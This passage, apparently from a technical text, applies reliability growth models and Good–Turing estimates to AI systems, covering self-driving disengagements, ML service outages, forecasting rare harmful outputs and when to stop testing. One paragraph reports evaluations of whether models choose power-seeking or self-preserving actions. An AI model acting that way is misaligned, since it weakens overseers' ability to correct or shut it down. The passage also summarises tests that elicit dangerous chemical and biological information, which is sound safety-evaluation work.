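The companies were developing their systems throughout the two years, but the fitted models do not include software versions. A falling curve could therefore reflect repairs, a new version or different driving conditions. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed, type of road or vehicle model. The rate per mile could fall without any repairs if a company moved its cars from busy streets to freeways, or stay flat while the number of faults fell if the company moved them to harder streets as the software improved.

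In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed data from the same two years with a simpler model, in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The rate fell by about 7 percent a month for Cruise and 14 percent for Pony AI, and rose by 1 percent for Zoox. For Waymo it fell by 2 percent a month, too little to distinguish from no change.

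Waymo's decline in disengagements had looked more convincing under the Poisson assumption that the variance of a count equals its mean. The variance of the monthly counts was about two times the mean for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or because routes changed. Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to account for this and concluded that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress. Their conclusion is more cautious than that of the 2021 paper, which found that reliability was improving overall.

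The reanalysis can't settle whether the totals have a limit, because it assumes they do. If monthly mileage stays the same, a rate that falls by a constant percentage each month implies a limit, as in Goel and Okumoto's model.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation, and the record omits dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

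### Retrained classifiers and updated services

Pan and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Zakaria Faddi and colleagues (2025) in which retraining was the repair. Faddi's team trained an image classifier, attacked it with small distortions designed to cause mistakes, and counted misclassifications as they retrained it. Reliability growth models matched the counts more closely when they included the strength and mix of the attacks. But accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered, so neither a curve that approaches a limit nor one that slows steadily describes the whole process.

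In another study that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers injected errors into the parts of a simulated car that detect objects and estimate its position. An error in one part could trigger errors in others, so reliability models that treated the parts as independent did worse than one that allowed for triggering. Adding up separate failure rates, as in Miller's construction, could therefore give inaccurate results for systems made of several trained models.

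*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) examines the longest record, which covers seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Most of these outages are not failures of a trained model. An outage interrupts or degrades a service, and a model can give wrong answers without doing either. In the last three years of the record, staff attributed only 2.9 percent of outages to machine learning, 18.6 percent to experiments and 11.3 percent to data, while more than half had no label for their cause.

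Developers updated the services as often as daily, adding faults as well as removing them. Yim therefore argues that growth models with a fixed number of faults are unsuitable. Outages became much less frequent after about 40 months, but in the last three years the monthly counts varied around a stable average. The cumulative total thus kept rising at a steady pace, which supports neither a limit nor a logarithmic curve. Developers adding faults about as fast as they removed them could explain this pattern, but so could operational mistakes.

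Yim got better results by forecasting from the pattern of past counts, without estimating the number of faults. For one cause of outages, the best full-year forecasts were within 6 percent of the actual total.

AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, don't yet have a comparable public record. Pan and colleagues point out that collections of agent incidents usually leave out how much the agents were used. Ten unsafe actions in a thousand hours of work would look the same as ten in a million. To fit a growth curve, developers would need to record each failure with the number of task-hours or tool calls and the agent's version.

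### Forecasting rare behaviour in a fixed model

Studying one version of a model under controlled conditions avoids the problem of updates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast whether a model will behave in a particular harmful way when it receives many more requests.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. To measure elicitation probability, they either calculate the model's probability of giving a particular answer or sample many answers to the same request. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001, so it is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as a request at 0.000001.

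A larger sample of requests tends to include a more dangerous one. The forecast assumes that −ln p falls as a power of n, where p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes this relationship a straight line against ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

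Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 percent of elicitation probabilities start at 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent at 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Repeating that step gives the forecast:

| Requests | Size of the exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
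| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

No request in the original test was likely to produce a harmful answer, but the worst of a million requests would do so about one time in 15.

The method doesn't need a total number of faults because it doesn't attribute failures to particular faults. It forecasts the probability of one specified behaviour, however many causes that behaviour has. The curve eventually levels off, but only because a probability can't exceed one, so the levelling off is not evidence that a trained model has a limited number of faults.

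### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models, including two base models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

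The direction of the errors matters for safety. The forecasts, which fitted a line to the ten highest scores, were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. Most requests are far from causing a failure, so a curve that fits them well can still be wrong about the few dangerous ones. Equal-rate reliability models have a similar weakness.

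The average error was a factor of only about 1.5 in a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model given different instructions for its job would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to these questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended tasks.

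A model can also be unsafe at scale even if no single request is very dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 requests, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

These results cover releases at most about a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but they haven't shown that it does. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Attackers who learn from each attempt would change the distribution, and with it the highest probabilities. The developer also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't predict a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

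### The Good–Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that does address unknown kinds of failure. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind from the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of failures so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If testers have recorded 200 failures and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40/200, or 20 percent.

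This works because, if the failures are independent draws from the same distribution, any order of the 200 is equally likely. If they are shuffled, the last one is of a kind not seen earlier only if it is one of those 40, which has a 20 percent chance. So 20 percent is a fair estimate of the chance that the 200th failure was of a new kind, and the chance for the 201st is almost the same.

The 20 percent is the chance per failure, not per request. If the 200 failures came from 20,000 requests, the chance that the next request reveals a new kind of failure is about 40/20,000, or 0.2 percent.

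The same idea works for a reliability growth curve. If nobody repairs the faults, fault i has caused exactly one failure by time t with probability φᵢte^(−φᵢt). Adding over all the faults gives

expected number of faults seen exactly once = Σφᵢte^(−φᵢt) = tλ(t)

where λ(t) is the rate at which testers find new faults. Testers can therefore estimate this rate by dividing the number of faults seen exactly once by the time spent testing. The formula is the same for finite and infinite models, so they don't have to choose between them.

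The number of faults seen once behaves differently in the two families. In the earlier example with 100 equal faults, it would fall from about 37 at hour 100 to 3 at hour 500. Under the logarithmic curve, it would rise from about 43 to 65. But in a finite program with a wide spread of failure rates, the number could stay steady for years, as it does at about nine in the 160-fault program.

The estimate is valid only if the system and its operational profile stay the same. If developers removed each fault after its first failure, every fault would appear exactly once, and the estimate would always be 100 percent.

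The estimate can also be inaccurate in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee, proved by McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any number of kinds, however common each is. With 95 percent confidence, the true chance is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate for 200 failures and within about 4 points for 20,000. The guarantee covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller.

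### Treating test results as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing. Ecologists use a sample of insects from a forest to estimate how many species they have missed. In Böhme's version, each test input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path it takes through the program or the fault it triggers. A tester who has found no vulnerabilities can still estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

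Böhme tried the method on six programs, using a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had found, so the inputs were not independent. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. But the estimated chance applies only to that fuzzer, not to users or attackers who choose their inputs differently.

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, which raises the same difficulty as estimating N. A common formula, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 40 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, it adds 40 undiscovered kinds. If only 10 were seen twice, it adds 80. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 20 percent in both cases. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes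 Chao's formula as a lower bound, so even the larger figure could leave out any number of very rare kinds.

### The effect of grouping

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind depends on how testers group failures. The payroll assistant failed eight times, agreeing with employees' false claims four times and inventing facts four times. If testers count every failing input as its own kind, all eight kinds appear once and the estimate is 100 percent. If they group failures by subject, overtime appears twice and the other six subjects appear once, so the estimate is six in eight, or 75 percent. If they group failures by type of behaviour, each of the two types appears four times, so the estimate is zero.

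Grouping by wording, as in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tends to raise the estimate because paraphrases count as separate kinds. The paper therefore treats its estimates as upper limits.

An estimate of zero from broad grouping can be more dangerous, because it looks like a reason to stop testing. Eight failures are too few to rule out a new kind. If the payroll assistant's next failure revealed an employee's salary to a colleague, testers would have missed an important kind of failure. A developer should therefore group together failures that the same repair or precaution would cover, and collect many more failures before relying on the estimate.

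### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers usually check results as they come in and stop testing when the risk seems low enough. This makes an ordinary confidence limit on the risk unreliable, because a developer who checks it after every test is likely to stop when it happens to be too low. Li and colleagues designed a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

Their method is like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least, say, 1 percent. In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each test with one cuts the stake to a hundredth of its value. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. If it reaches $20, the developer can reject the claim with 95 percent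 confidence. Reaching $20 takes about 301 tests in a row without a new kind of failure.

A single early discovery would take nearly all of that gambler's money. The developer also doesn't know in advance when discoveries will become rare, so Li and colleagues spread the stake over many starting times and bet sizes. On real sessions with coding agents, their limits were tighter than those they got from the Good–Turing estimate, even when the Good–Turing limits allowed for only one check.

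A low limit means that new kinds of failure have become rare in the tested use, but there may still be infinitely many kinds. The method also assumes that the developer doesn't change the agent during testing.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also adapts software reliability methods to language models, but it estimates the chance of failure instead of the chance of a new kind of failure. The method needs an operational profile and lets users choose what counts as a failure. Like Li and colleagues' limit, its result applies only to the kind of use the profile describes.

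### A proposed logarithmic curve for kinds of failure

*The Architecture of Errors* comes closest to proposing a growth curve for the failures of language models. Its logarithmic formula for one area of use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, puts the number of kinds found after T failures at no more than

A + σ ln T

until it reaches a limit set by that area. Across all possible uses, it assumes no limit. It therefore combines the two families, with an infinite model for language models in general and a finite one for each fixed application.

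It sets σ at about 1.85, based on published lists that sort roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures into 8 to 20 categories. If the number of kinds followed the formula exactly, each new kind would take about 1.7 times as many failures as the last. Finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

These numbers are weak evidence about faults because researchers chose the categories. They usually want a list short enough to use, so a large collection of failures may end up with about as many categories as a small one. On one set of programming problems, two categories covered 86 percent of failures. One of them was AssertionError, which Python raises when a check fails, and in this kind of test almost any mistake in the program's logic can cause it.

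The lists also give only a final count for each collection, often pooled from many models. If researchers instead counted the kinds of failure in growing samples from one fixed application, the count could level off, grow logarithmically, or grow faster than that, as the number of different words does in ordinary text.
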